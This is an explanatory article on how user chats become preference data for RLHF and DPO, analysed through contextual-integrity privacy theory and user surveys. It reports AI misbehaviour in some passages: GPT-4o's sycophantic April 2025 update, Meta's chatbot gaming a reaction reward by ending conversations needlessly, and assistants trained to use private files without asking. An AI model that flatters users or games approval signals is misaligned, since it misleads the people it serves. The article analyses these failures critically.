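# Privacy norms and consent limits on learning model behavior from user conversations

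## How user conversations become training data for model behavior

Companies that run chatbots keep logs of what people type, and several of the largest train later models on some of those logs. This raises the old privacy question of whether information given for one purpose may be used for another, and the newer technical question of how much a trained model can reveal about the people whose words it was trained on. Answering either question requires some knowledge of what happens to a conversation after it ends.

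ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar services run on large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers first pre-train a model on a vast body of text, which gives it general knowledge and command of language. Post-training then shapes its behavior, including how long its answers run, how warm they sound, and when it declines a request. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists the public internet, partner organizations, and the company's users, trainers and researchers as sources of training material. Conversations are especially useful for post-training because they record how people react to the model's answers.

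### From a chat to a preference record

In a hypothetical case, Dana, a 38-year-old nurse in a small town, tells a chatbot that her psychiatrist wants to move her from an antidepressant to lithium and that her employer does not know she is ill. She asks what the first weeks are like. The service shows two answers side by side and asks which she prefers. She picks the one that explains the blood tests, common side effects and warning signs over a short one that refers her back to her psychiatrist.

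The log now holds her messages, both answers and her choice. Companies describe the next steps only in outline, and the order may differ by company. Software first checks whether her account settings allow training. ChatGPT conversations are eligible unless the user opts out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

Developers then filter the data. OpenAI reduces the amount of personal information in its training datasets before using them, and Anthropic runs automated tools that filter or obfuscate sensitive data. Such tools can catch a name or a phone number, but "nurse", "small town" and "lithium" are harder to catch because none of them identifies anyone alone. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a 35-year-old Bay Area software engineer with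 early-onset Parkinson's asks about switching drugs. Together, such details may re-identify a person even after every direct identifier is removed. Removing the details as well would make the record less useful for training, because they are part of what makes one answer better than the other.

Developers also sample chats for human review. Google sends a subset of Gemini chats to reviewers, who judge whether responses were low quality, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says the company disconnects chats from the user's account before service providers receive them. Dana labeled her own chat when she picked B, so no reviewer needs to label it.

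The result is a preference record, which contains a prompt, two candidate responses, and a label marking the preferred one. The prompt can be far more sensitive than the label. Dana's label is a single bit, while her prompt is a piece of her medical history. A paid annotator who compares two answers to somebody else's prompt contributes only the label, but Cho and Sun stress that when the user supplies both, the whole record needs protecting.

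### From preference records to a changed model

Developers usually turn such choices into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of someone preferring B to A depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(B preferred to A, given x) = σ( r(x, B) − r(x, A) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

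The function σ, called the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

Nobody can observe the scores directly, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. This can be a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, as Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023) describe in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*. Write y⁺ for the response the person chose and y⁻ for the one they rejected. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is for one record

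reward-model loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Suppose the reward model scores B at 1.2 and A at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model gives Dana a 69% chance of preferring B, and the loss on her record is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. She chose B, so the update widens the gap slightly. If she had chosen A, the loss would have been 1.17, and the update would have pushed the gap in the other direction more than twice as strongly.

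Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the finished reward model to train the language model itself. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training assigns to response y, and π₀(y|x) the probability under the reference model, which is the same model before preference training. Training seeks responses with a high value of

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

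The first term rewards responses that people would probably like. The second term penalizes drift from the reference model, and the positive number β sets the weight of that penalty. Without the penalty, the model could overfit to a limited set of preferences and lose abilities it already had.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets by without a separate reward model. The policy that maximizes the average of R has a known form, in which π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) multiplied by e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving for r gives β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both responses answer the same prompt, so that term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

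DPO loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

When training starts, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on Dana's record is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training makes answer B twice as likely as before and answer A half as likely, the loss falls only to 0.63 with β at 0.1. To reach the 69% in the earlier example, the odds between the two answers would have to shift by a factor of about 3,000, so a small β permits large changes in behavior.

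### What counts as feedback

Dana's choice was explicit feedback because she knew she was giving an opinion on the answers. Developers also get implicit feedback from what people do next.

| Signal | In Dana's chat | What a developer can learn | What it may disclose about her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A thumbs-down on A | The answer failed, for an unstated reason | Little in itself, but the conversation can come with it |
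| Side-by-side choice | She picks B | Which of two answers serves better | She wants detail, perhaps because she has half decided to start |
| Rephrasing | She asks again, "for someone on night shifts" | What the first answer lacked | Her working hours |
| Correction | "No, I take ibuprofen too" | The exact error | A second drug |
| Leaving | She closes the window | Hard to say: satisfied, or gave up | When she uses the service, and for how long |

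Ratings are scarce. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot receive a "Love" reaction, a heart the user adds by a long press. A rating can also give the company more data than the user may expect. At OpenAI, a thumbs up or down can bring the entire conversation into training, even if the user has opted out. Anthropic also stores the whole related conversation, according to *Is my data used for model training?*

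Implicit feedback is far more common than explicit feedback, though estimates vary with the method. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. The model classed 26.5% of them as renewed attempts that contained feedback and 1.25% as praise. After the fifth turn, renewed attempts with feedback made up 83%. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, checked 34 first follow-ups from the same collection by hand and found feedback in 30. Their sample was tiny and they defined feedback differently, but automatic detection also misses much of the feedback. GPT-4o-mini, prompted with worked examples, found only 36% of what the human annotators had marked.

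Training can also draw on signals that accumulate over a user's history. Jin and colleagues summarized each user's history in a "persona", a short description of what that person tends to want, and trained the model to use it when answering. A single correction discloses a fact or two about the user, but a persona built from months of corrections comes closer to a profile.

### Why developers want the data

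Paid annotators are expensive and work with prompts they did not write, while most of what users reveal in ordinary conversation goes unused. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant missed opportunity. Its method needs neither labels nor a reward model. The same model evaluates its earlier answer twice, once given only the conversation up to that point and once with the user's next message added. Training then lowers the probability of words that the added message makes less likely and raises the probability of words that it makes more likely.

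They applied this to 14,000 WildChat conversations. The open model Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, and also improved on the other benchmarks. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but did worse on hard math and coding prompts. The gains are mostly modest. The method matters more for privacy than its scores do, because the user's own sentences are the training signal and there is no separate label to protect.

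Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite answers that users complained about to address the complaints, then treated each rewrite as preferred and the original as rejected. Users can therefore generate preference records without touching a rating button. Ten human judges favored the resulting model over its starting point in 72.6% of comparisons. Most of the benefit on automated tests depended on filtering out poor feedback. Without filtering, the gain on a test built around individual users' preferences was 2.5 points instead of 23.4. Training on feedback from 1,268 people also worked better than training on the same amount from ten, which gives developers a reason to collect a little from many users.

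Liu and colleagues are more doubtful. After training on answers rewritten to address users' complaints, the model Vicuna-7B improved from 6.09 to as much as 6.86 on a set of short questions, but fell from 26.0 to 23.4 on longer, harder ones in the worse of two runs. Praise was also a poor guide, since some users praise a model for complying with requests it should have refused.

Tests on live products give stronger evidence that the data can change model behavior. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, converts users' reactions into rewards and can release an updated model as often as every five hours. In a randomized comparison, the updated model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

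Meta's experiment showed that training a chatbot to pursue approval can make it less helpful. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of history, to predict Love reactions. They then weighted that prediction alongside helpfulness and safety when training the chatbot. At the highest weight, Love reactions rose by 28% in live tests, while the helpfulness score dropped by 16%. The chatbot also began to end conversations needlessly. People often react to a farewell with a heart, and the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

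### The sycophancy episode of April 2025

A larger failure of the same kind had already reached the public on April 24 and 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

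Before release, standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because the users had responded well. It began restoring the previous version on April 28. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

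OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and it had made several changes at once, including changes to memory, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed to the problem. Still, each rating was one person's judgment of one answer, and together the ratings helped change the advice that everyone else received, including people who had never rated anything.

### Other uses of the same log

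Training is one of several things a company can do with Dana's conversation. The service has to process it to answer her. It may also keep details in memory to tailor her later chats; OpenAI has separate settings for memory and model improvement. Staff and software may inspect the conversation for abuse. Google uses chats for protection, with some help from human reviewers, even when a user has turned off activity saving. Google also includes chats in aggregate metrics on how people use its service.

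Advertising is a separate use of conversations. Google states that it does not use Gemini chats to show ads and would announce any change. OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ* mentions separate controls for ad personalization where ChatGPT carries ads. Abuse monitoring and training can overlap, however. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that enforce its usage policy.

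Most of these uses leave something a company can identify and delete, such as a memory entry or a flagged file. Training on Dana's record instead makes tiny changes to a great many weights, the numbers that make up the model, and these mix with changes from everyone else's records. OpenAI says its models therefore keep no copies of their training data. Wu and colleagues, however, worried that a model might learn one user's text and repeat it later, and turned to differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one contribution can change the result.

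Training on a conversation also affects other users. A memory changes the answers Dana later gets, while a trained model serves strangers, at Cursor possibly within hours. Training is also hard to reverse. Opting out at OpenAI covers only new conversations, and deleting a chat at Anthropic keeps it out of future training, but neither changes existing models. To undo the April update, OpenAI restored the whole previous model rather than removing the effect of the ratings from the weights.

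## Contextual integrity applied to the reuse of chats

Deciding which uses of Dana's conversation are acceptable requires an account of what privacy is. Privacy scholars now rely most on contextual integrity, a theory developed by Helen Nissenbaum, who teaches information science at Cornell Tech. It defines privacy as the flow of information according to the norms of the social setting it came from, rather than as secrecy or personal control.

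In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) tried to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places. A street camera records only what any passer-by could see, so a theory of privacy based on secrecy gives little ground for objecting to it. She took the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that society is divided into spheres, each with its own rules about who should get what, and applied it to information. Her 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*, turned this into a procedure for assessing new technology.

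### The five parameters

Each norm about information has five parts. When Dana describes her symptoms to her psychiatrist, they are:

- the sender, Dana
- the recipient, her psychiatrist
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about, who is again Dana
- the type of information, here symptoms and medication
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information passes, here medical confidentiality

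A change in any one of them can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. Dana is unlikely to object if the psychiatrist consults a specialist, but she will object if he sells her file to a marketing company. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, points out that ten strangers each glancing into a shopper's cart on a different day is not equivalent to one company recording the cart every time.

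The transmission principle, the least familiar of the five parameters, is the condition under which information flows. It can be confidentiality, need, legal compulsion, reciprocity, notice, sale or consent. In this theory, consent is therefore only one possible condition and has no special power to make a flow acceptable.

Norms come from law, professional codes and habit, and they become entrenched as people come to rely on them. The strict confidentiality of American tax returns, for example, developed over about 150 years. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) recounts that in 1925 Treasury Secretary Andrew Mellon compared filing a return to confiding in one's lawyer. Taxpayers disclose their income partly because they expect the government not to share it. Nissenbaum gives entrenched norms the benefit of the doubt because she sees them as settled compromises between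 people with different interests.

A practice that breaks such a norm is a prima facie violation, meaning it counts as one unless it can be adequately justified. To judge this, Nissenbaum compares the old and new practices at three levels. She asks whose interests gain and lose, how the change affects general values such as fairness and autonomy, and whether the practice serves the purposes of the context itself. The last question separates her method from an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. For example, physicians must report certain diseases to public health officials, which departs from strict confidentiality. *Privacy in Context* defends this departure because it supports the values of health care, not because other people's interests outweigh the patient's.

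### Doctor, diary and code editor

To judge the reuse of Dana's chat by contextual integrity, we first have to specify which context she was in. She may ask the same chatbot about lithium in the morning, complain to it about her marriage at lunch and give it broken Python code to fix at night.

Nissenbaum met the same difficulty with the internet and argued that it is not a context. Customers can expect a bank to follow the same privacy rules online as in a branch. Where an online activity has no obvious counterpart, she looks for one with a similar function. Searching the web resembles research in a library, so search histories deserve the confidentiality that many librarians give to borrowing records. By this reasoning, a chatbot is not a context either. The lithium question belongs to health care or a related context, and the Python to work or study.

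A chat about side effects is near health care but not part of it, because a chatbot has no license and has sworn no oath. Asking about side effects is also a bit like looking them up in a library, and worrying about an employer is a bit like writing in a diary. All three comparisons imply confidentiality, so the choice among them hardly affects the basic norm, but it matters more for secondary uses. Teaching hospitals, which *Privacy in Context* names as a context nested inside health care, train students on real patients, while diaries have no tradition of such use.

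How a company presents its product also affects which privacy norms apply. Nissenbaum argues that a firm that presents its website as a bank or a university invites the public to hold it to the norms of banks or universities, and should partition its data accordingly. By that reasoning, a company that promotes its chatbot for health advice would owe health chats something close to medical confidentiality. It would have to sort conversations before training on them, which is difficult because one conversation can move from debugging code to discussing a divorce in a few messages. If software cannot separate the two reliably, the cautious choice is to apply the strictest norm that any part of the conversation calls for, even though this would exclude a lot of harmless text about code from training. Users may not draw these distinctions themselves. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based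 Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which the type of content had no detectable effect on what people found appropriate.

### One health conversation, six flows

Suppose the norm is that Dana's chat stays confidential except as needed to answer her. The table lists the five parameters for six things that could happen to the conversation.

| Flow | Sender | Recipient | Subject | Type of information | Transmission principle |
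|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | Dana | The chatbot service | Dana | Illness, drugs, worries about her job | In confidence, to get an answer |
| Abuse review | The service | Safety staff and their software | Dana | The flagged conversation | Need: only to prevent harm |
| Human labeling | The service | A paid reviewer | Dana | The chat without her account details | Notice in a privacy policy |
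| Reward-model training | The service | Its training system and engineers | Dana | Her prompt, two answers, her choice | An opt-out default she left on |
| Release of the trained model | The company | Anyone who uses the model | Dana, if anything traceable to her survives | General patterns, possibly pieces of her text | None that binds the recipients |
| Advertising | The service | Advertisers | Dana | An inference that she may have bipolar disorder | Sale |

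Using the information to answer Dana fits the norm, since Dana sent it for that purpose. But the recipient is unusual. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) cites early evidence that people may tell a humanlike chatbot more than they would tell another person, while the company behind it can store and analyze what they disclose indefinitely.

Abuse review changes the recipient and the transmission principle, so it is a prima facie violation. If it stays narrow, it is defensible for much the same reason as disease reporting. Anthropic uses flagged chats to train the models that enforce its usage policy, which is roughly consistent with the original purpose. Using the same chats to make the assistant more engaging would depart from that purpose.

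With human labeling, a stranger reads about Dana's illness. The nearest precedent is a hospital teaching round, but those doctors and students have professional duties, and the patient can see them. Removing Dana's account details changes the type of information and lowers the risk, although a reviewer from her county might still recognize a nurse who takes lithium. This flow violates a norm of confidentiality if the only safeguard is a sentence in a privacy policy. It could be acceptable if reviewers had an enforceable duty of secrecy, Dana knew that people might read the chat, and the reviews helped catch dangerous medical answers.

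Reward-model training is the hardest of the six to judge. The company already holds the conversation, and possibly no human reads it. Register and colleagues distinguish weak access, where a system merely acquires information, from strong access, where someone perceives or understands it. Automated training may involve only weak access, though they leave open whether AI systems could come to have strong access. Read literally, the five parameters have barely changed, but the information is being put to a new use. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged adding use as a sixth parameter, and Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that she was increasingly persuaded. Without it, the transmission principle has to account for the change in use. Dana passed on the information to get an answer, and training breaks that condition.

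So training is a prima facie violation as well, and the question is whether the purposes of health care justify it. Future patients may get better answers, and the company gets a better product, while Dana bears most of the privacy risk. But the answers may not improve, as Meta's experiment with Love reactions and OpenAI's sycophantic update show. Training could also discourage candor, a problem Nissenbaum describes in ordinary medicine, where patients who fear that information will reach the wrong people lie to their doctors or stay away. A chatbot user with the same fear might not mention her ibuprofen, which can raise lithium to harmful levels. On balance, there is a reasonable case for training that aims at accurate health answers and uses records stripped of identifying detail. The case for training on Dana's illness to make the product more likable is much weaker.

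Whether releasing the model violates privacy norms depends on what it has retained. If it has learned only that people starting a drug want to know the warning signs, nothing about Dana has reached anyone, and norms about personal information do not apply. If a stranger can extract her sentences from it, her information is open to the whole public, who are bound by no conditions. That violates privacy norms whether one compares the chatbot to a doctor, a library or a diary.

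Advertising changes the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle. Nissenbaum discusses the retailer Target, which worked out from purchases which customers were pregnant. She argues that an inferred pregnancy should keep the norms that apply to pregnancies, although companies tend to assume that if they may hold the purchases, they may also hold whatever they can infer from them. She adds that the inference may even justify tighter rules for the purchases. Likewise, a company's right to process Dana's questions does not entitle it to sell a guess about her diagnosis, so this flow violates contextual integrity. On Nissenbaum's account, the company can't justify the sale by saying that advertising pays for free medical information, because the source of the money doesn't settle the norms. People pay private hospitals and still expect more from them than the pursuit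 of profit.

### People who never used the service

Dana's chat mentions her psychiatrist and her employer. Suppose she adds that her brother took lithium after a breakdown that the family has kept private. This makes him a subject of the chat too, even though he has never used the app.

Contextual integrity covers people whom users mention in chats because it distinguishes the subject of information from its sender. Nissenbaum mentions the anger people feel when a good friend tells others about their troubled marriage. The friend learned the details properly but should not have passed them on. Talking about a relative's illness is usually less objectionable. Patients routinely tell doctors about their relatives' illnesses, and the relatives seldom mind if the information helps with treatment and goes no further. Telling a chatbot about a relative's illness to get an answer probably falls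 under the same norm.

Training on Dana's chat does not follow the norms of a family confidence, because it puts her brother's breakdown into a company's dataset without anyone asking him. Dana's account setting records her own choice, and it isn't obvious that she can make that choice for him. The company may not know who he is, and so may be unable to ask him. It can remove passages about other people before training, or argue that the purpose justifies using them without his consent. Removal is imperfect because "my brother" doesn't identify anyone until someone works out who Dana is.

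### Notice, consent and control

American privacy law still rests largely on notice and choice. Companies disclose what they do with data, and people who keep using the service have in effect agreed. Nissenbaum lists the usual complaints: the policies are long and legalistic, companies change them at will, the choice is often an opt-out, and refusing can mean going without something people need. Better consent forms might fix some of these problems, but her main objection is what she calls the transparency paradox. A notice that describes every flow of data is too long and technical for people to understand, while a short one leaves out details that might change their minds.

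For example, a full notice to Dana about preference training would have to cover sampling, filtering, human reviewers, reward models and the public release of the result. A short notice that the company uses chats to improve its models is true and easy to read, but she wouldn't learn from it whether a person may read about her lithium, or that rating an answer at OpenAI can override her opt-out.

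Patients also sign forms they barely understand before surgery. Nissenbaum thinks this works tolerably well because they are really trusting what stands behind the form: years of training, licensing boards, professional codes. Online, the form has to do everything. She would keep a role for consent, but only once there are substantive limits on what companies may do with the information. (What the law accepts as consent is a separate matter.)

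The main rival theory defines privacy as control. Charles Fried called it "the control we have over information about ourselves", a line that Shmatikov sets beside Nissenbaum's theory in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*. Register and colleagues connect this view to autonomy and self-presentation, since what others know about a person affects how they treat that person. For a control theorist, the trouble with training under an opt-out default is that Dana may never have decided anything. If the company asked her plainly and she said yes, the objection would no longer apply, whether her chats were used for advertising or for reward models.

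A consent-based view accommodates people who differ from the norm better than contextual integrity does. Dana might gladly donate her chat if it would spare another patient a bad first week, while someone else might refuse any reuse of a question about soup. Consent also gives courts a more definite standard. Diamantis points out in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that an undisclosed use is a clear violation under a consent-based theory, whereas contextual integrity may yield no clear violations at all.

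But Dana largely loses control over a record once the company has trained a model on it. She also cannot control what a company infers about her from the chats of thousands of similar people, and her control over information about her brother is part of the problem. Preference training therefore seems to need some limits that apply regardless of what Dana agrees to, such as a bar on selling inferences about her health and on releasing a model that can repeat her words. Within those limits, she should get a choice before training starts. This combination of limits and choice is fairly close to Nissenbaum's own position.

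### Objections to the theory

Critics doubt that any norms exist for chatbots. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, argues that norms get their authority from the context in which they developed. Library confidentiality developed in libraries, so applying it to web search undercuts the reason for trusting it. If a technology disrupts the norms and values of its context, analysts can apply contextual integrity only after new norms have settled.

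Nissenbaum partly answered this in 2011 by proposing that, where there is no precedent, norms be derived from the purposes of the activity. By 2019 she held that an evaluation need not begin with a precedent. Prégent responds that disruptive technology unsettles the purposes too. That seems right about AI companions, because people haven't agreed what such a relationship is for. It is less convincing about Dana, who wants to know whether a drug is safe, as patients did before chatbots existed. *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) warns of the opposite error, in which people who regard AI as new ethical ground disregard the norms already in force where they apply it.

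Critics also object that the theory favors existing practice. In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, van de Poel (2022) worries about technology that reinforces an old injustice without breaking any entrenched norm. With chat training, the more pressing worry is that a new practice will become an accepted norm. Diamantis argues that companies can move in steps too small to provoke anyone, with each step becoming the baseline for the next. Lawsuits may not stop them, because a company can modify the practice and try again if it loses, and winning gradually changes what people expect. If most chatbots train on chats by default for ten years, an analyst who judges the practice by users' expectations will find nothing wrong with it.

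Nissenbaum replies that entrenched norms are only presumed to be right, and that her three-level comparison can reveal bad conventions as well as bad new practices. This helps only if somebody makes the comparison, which nobody will do for a change they haven't noticed. One could guard against drift by taking the baseline from medicine or libraries instead of from chatbot companies' recent practices. But Prégent rules out such borrowing between contexts, so it is hard to accept both criticisms in full.

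Finally, people can apply the theory to the same facts and disagree. Prégent notes that one could compare web search to newspapers or television instead of libraries, and that even in libraries, the USA Patriot Act conflicted with librarians' own rule of confidentiality. Diamantis had to show a driver's license to get his son a library card, so he reasons that if Google is a library, perhaps it may demand identification before a search. He expects the side with better lawyers to win such arguments. A chatbot company's lawyers would describe Dana as a consumer helping to improve a product, and that description would have some basis in fact.

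Diamantis does not claim that any rival theory would do better, and people also argue about what counts as consent. The disagreement also varies across the six flows. Selling a guess about Dana's diagnosis violates the norms of medicine, libraries and diaries, and so does a model that recites her messages. The choice of comparison matters most for human labeling and reward-model training, the two flows that developers most need to know about.

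### Training on chats and keeping secrets are different questions

Machine-learning researchers have also used contextual integrity, mostly to test whether a model discloses information to the wrong party. For example, an assistant with access to Dana's email might mention lithium to her employer while rescheduling one of her shifts. These tests cover information flowing out of a model in use. They don't assess whether the company should have trained on her chat, which is an earlier flow into the model, so a model could pass them even if it was trained on conversations the company had no right to use.

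Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, reviewed nine works that apply contextual integrity to language models and judged that eight departed from its basic idea of privacy as appropriate information flow. Some counted leaks of sensitive facts, while others checked compliance with statutes such as HIPAA, the US health privacy law. But laws can differ from privacy norms. Photographing a stranger on a train, for example, may be legal and still violate that person's privacy. Similarly, a company that cites its terms of service to justify training on chats has shown at most that the use is lawful.

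The two questions are related in one respect. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that training a model to be helpful can make it worse at judging what to keep private. The experiment fine-tuned identical models on two datasets of office-assistant tasks. In one, the assistant chose which emails and files to use without asking, while in the other it asked the user first. The requests and the usefulness of the responses were the same in both. On privacy tests outside office work, the models trained on the examples without asking did worse at respecting contextual norms. If users' ratings reward this kind of unprompted use of information, training on Dana's preferences could make the next model less careful with other people's information, even if it never reveals hers.

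## What users say and do about the reuse of their chats

Researchers can partly establish which norms apply to chatbots by asking users what they find acceptable. Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% of whom rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, above emails and social media posts but below texts and phone calls. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral, the users averaged 64 for privacy concerns about their ChatGPT conversations and 40 for believing that such chats would stay private.

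### The vignette experiment

The main part of the survey was an experiment with vignettes, short scenarios that differ in a few details. In each one, an organization or researcher had obtained the participant's ChatGPT conversations. Software filled in seven details at random:

- the recipient: a big tech company, a hospital, a government agency, an insurer, a charitable foundation, or a university researcher in computer science or social science
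- the recipient's location: the United States, the European Union or China
- the purpose: training future AI models, improving user experience with AI, creating a public research dataset, studying AI's risks to society, fighting terrorism, assessing mental health, predicting human behavior or personalizing advertising
- the content: all conversations, or only those about work, relationships, health, or legal and ethical questions
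- consent: whether anyone had asked the participant beforehand, merely informed them, or done neither
- anonymity: anonymized or not
- identifiers: whether software had removed personally identifying information

Each participant read 30 vignettes and rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the use of their data was appropriate and that it would concern them. This gave 9,000 ratings on each scale. The vignette details can be combined in 10,080 ways, so each combination appeared less than once on average. The design supports estimates of the average effect of each detail, but not assessments of particular combinations.

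Tran and colleagues fitted a linear mixed model to each scale. In simplified form,

rating = baseline + effects of the seven details + the participant's own offset + error

The offset accounts for people who rate everything high or low. In the baseline vignette, an American hospital asks for consent and then receives all of someone's conversations, anonymized and with identifiers removed, to improve user experience with AI. The model predicts ratings of 41.4 for appropriateness and 62.4 for concern. The table shows how much some changes to the vignette shift these predictions, with p-values in parentheses. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the changed detail had no effect.

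| Change from the baseline | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody informed the participant | −4.15 (<0.001) | +2.42 (<0.001) |
| Informed, but not asked | −0.37 (0.60) | +0.23 (0.75) |
| Identifiers left in | −2.03 (<0.001) | +2.33 (<0.001) |
| Not anonymized | −1.36 (0.02) | +1.12 (0.06) |
| Big tech company as recipient | +1.28 (0.23) | +0.18 (0.87) |
| Purpose: training future AI models | −0.38 (0.74) | +0.54 (0.63) |
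| Purpose: personalizing advertising | −0.71 (0.54) | +0.08 (0.94) |
| Only health conversations | −0.44 (0.61) | +1.26 (0.16) |

The published results contain a few small errors. They give p below 0.001 for the effect of anonymization on appropriateness, but the reported t-value of −2.36 implies a p-value of 0.02, which is the one shown here. The appropriateness results for location seem to repeat those for two of the recipients, so the finding that location had no effect is more reliable for concern than for appropriateness.

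Even the statistically significant effects are small. Removing all three safeguards lowers appropriateness ratings by about 7.5 points, a quarter of their standard deviation of 31. The baseline rating, with all three in place, is below neutral, so the safeguards made sharing less objectionable but still not acceptable to the average participant.

Consent also mattered less than the paper's summary suggests. Participants objected more when they were not told about the sharing, but asking for their consent made no detectable difference compared with only informing them. A company could cite this to defend training with notice and an opt-out, but it should also report that the average participant thought the sharing was inappropriate in both cases.

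### Whether recipient and purpose really make no difference

Recipient, purpose, content and location had no significant effect on either scale. Participants rated sharing with an insurer about the same as sharing with a hospital. This fits poorly with contextual integrity, which holds that the recipient and the type of information matter. Of the theory's five parameters, only the transmission principle seemed to affect the ratings.

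The sample was large enough to rule out big effects of purpose. For AI training, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on appropriateness ratings runs from about −2.7 to +1.9 points. The study could have missed smaller effects, because each purpose appeared in only about 1,100 vignettes, while about 4,500 left the identifiers in. Leaving in the identifiers moved ratings by two points, but a purpose effect of that size would probably not have been statistically significant.

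A bigger problem is that contextual integrity depends on the combination of recipient, purpose and content. Dana might let a hospital use her health chats to assess mental health, yet object if it used her legal questions for advertising. Averaging over random purposes and contents could hide the difference between a hospital and an insurer. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate more complex flows without risking more false positives.

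Anonymity and identifiers varied independently, so about a quarter of the vignettes implausibly described conversations as anonymized but still containing personally identifying information. Participants may also have skimmed, since the thirty paragraphs were nearly identical. In a pilot, the researchers made participants spend at least five seconds on each vignette, but they dropped the rule because it lengthened the survey and participants liked it less. The three details that affected the ratings were also the only ones whose wording could include "not", which is easy to spot when skimming.

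Other answers from the same people suggest that purpose does matter, even though Tran and colleagues added these questions after preregistering the study and asked what people were willing to do, not what they found appropriate. Willingness averaged 63 for giving a chatbot their chat history in return for more personalized answers, 48 for using it to improve search results, and 27 for using it to make their social media posts more popular.

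The experiment is weak evidence about preference training. "Training future AI models" was one of the eight purposes, but no vignette mentioned ratings, choices between answers or reward models. The vignettes also described conversations being "shared with" a recipient, so participants never judged a company that fits a reward model to chats it already holds.

### Training worries people less than other uses

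A British survey found much clearer differences between uses. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, questioned 211 adults who used a chatbot at least monthly. They left privacy out of the study's title and description to avoid attracting people already worried about it. Participants read ten scenarios, said whether they had heard of each before, and rated their concern on a five-point scale. The table gives seven of the ten, with the share who chose one of the top two points.

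| Scenario | Had heard of it | Quite or very concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains its models on chats | 75.8% | 9.0% |
| Information stays in the model after the user deletes the original | 51.7% | 30.4% |
| The company's staff read a chat | 39.8% | 25.2% |
| Another user makes the chatbot output people's personal data | 26.5% | 42.1% |
| Advertisers buy insights from health chats | 39.3% | 51.7% |
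| Credit agencies buy predictions based on budgeting chats | 19.9% | 59.2% |
| Hackers leak chats and names | 51.7% | 63.0% |

Training was the most familiar scenario and the least worrying, with 74% not at all or only slightly concerned. Selling inferences to advertisers worried far more people, which fits the contextual integrity analysis of that flow. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of purpose, because some scenarios also included a harm, such as damage to the user's credit score in the one about credit agencies. Still, the same people did not regard all reuse as equally bad.

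Many users had heard of training but did not understand its consequences. Malki and colleagues showed participants a mock-up of a settings page and asked what opting out would do. Just over half (54%) correctly answered that it would stop future training but not remove what the model had already learned. Another 36% thought it would also remove what the model had learned from them, and 10% thought the company would continue training regardless. Participants also misunderstood deletion. About 43% expected the model to lose the patterns it had learned from their chats within days of deletion, while 47% correctly answered that it never would.

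Malki and colleagues suspect that participants thought of training as improving an app in some general way. That would explain why so few worried about training while 42% worried about a chatbot giving out other users' data, a risk that training on chats helps create.

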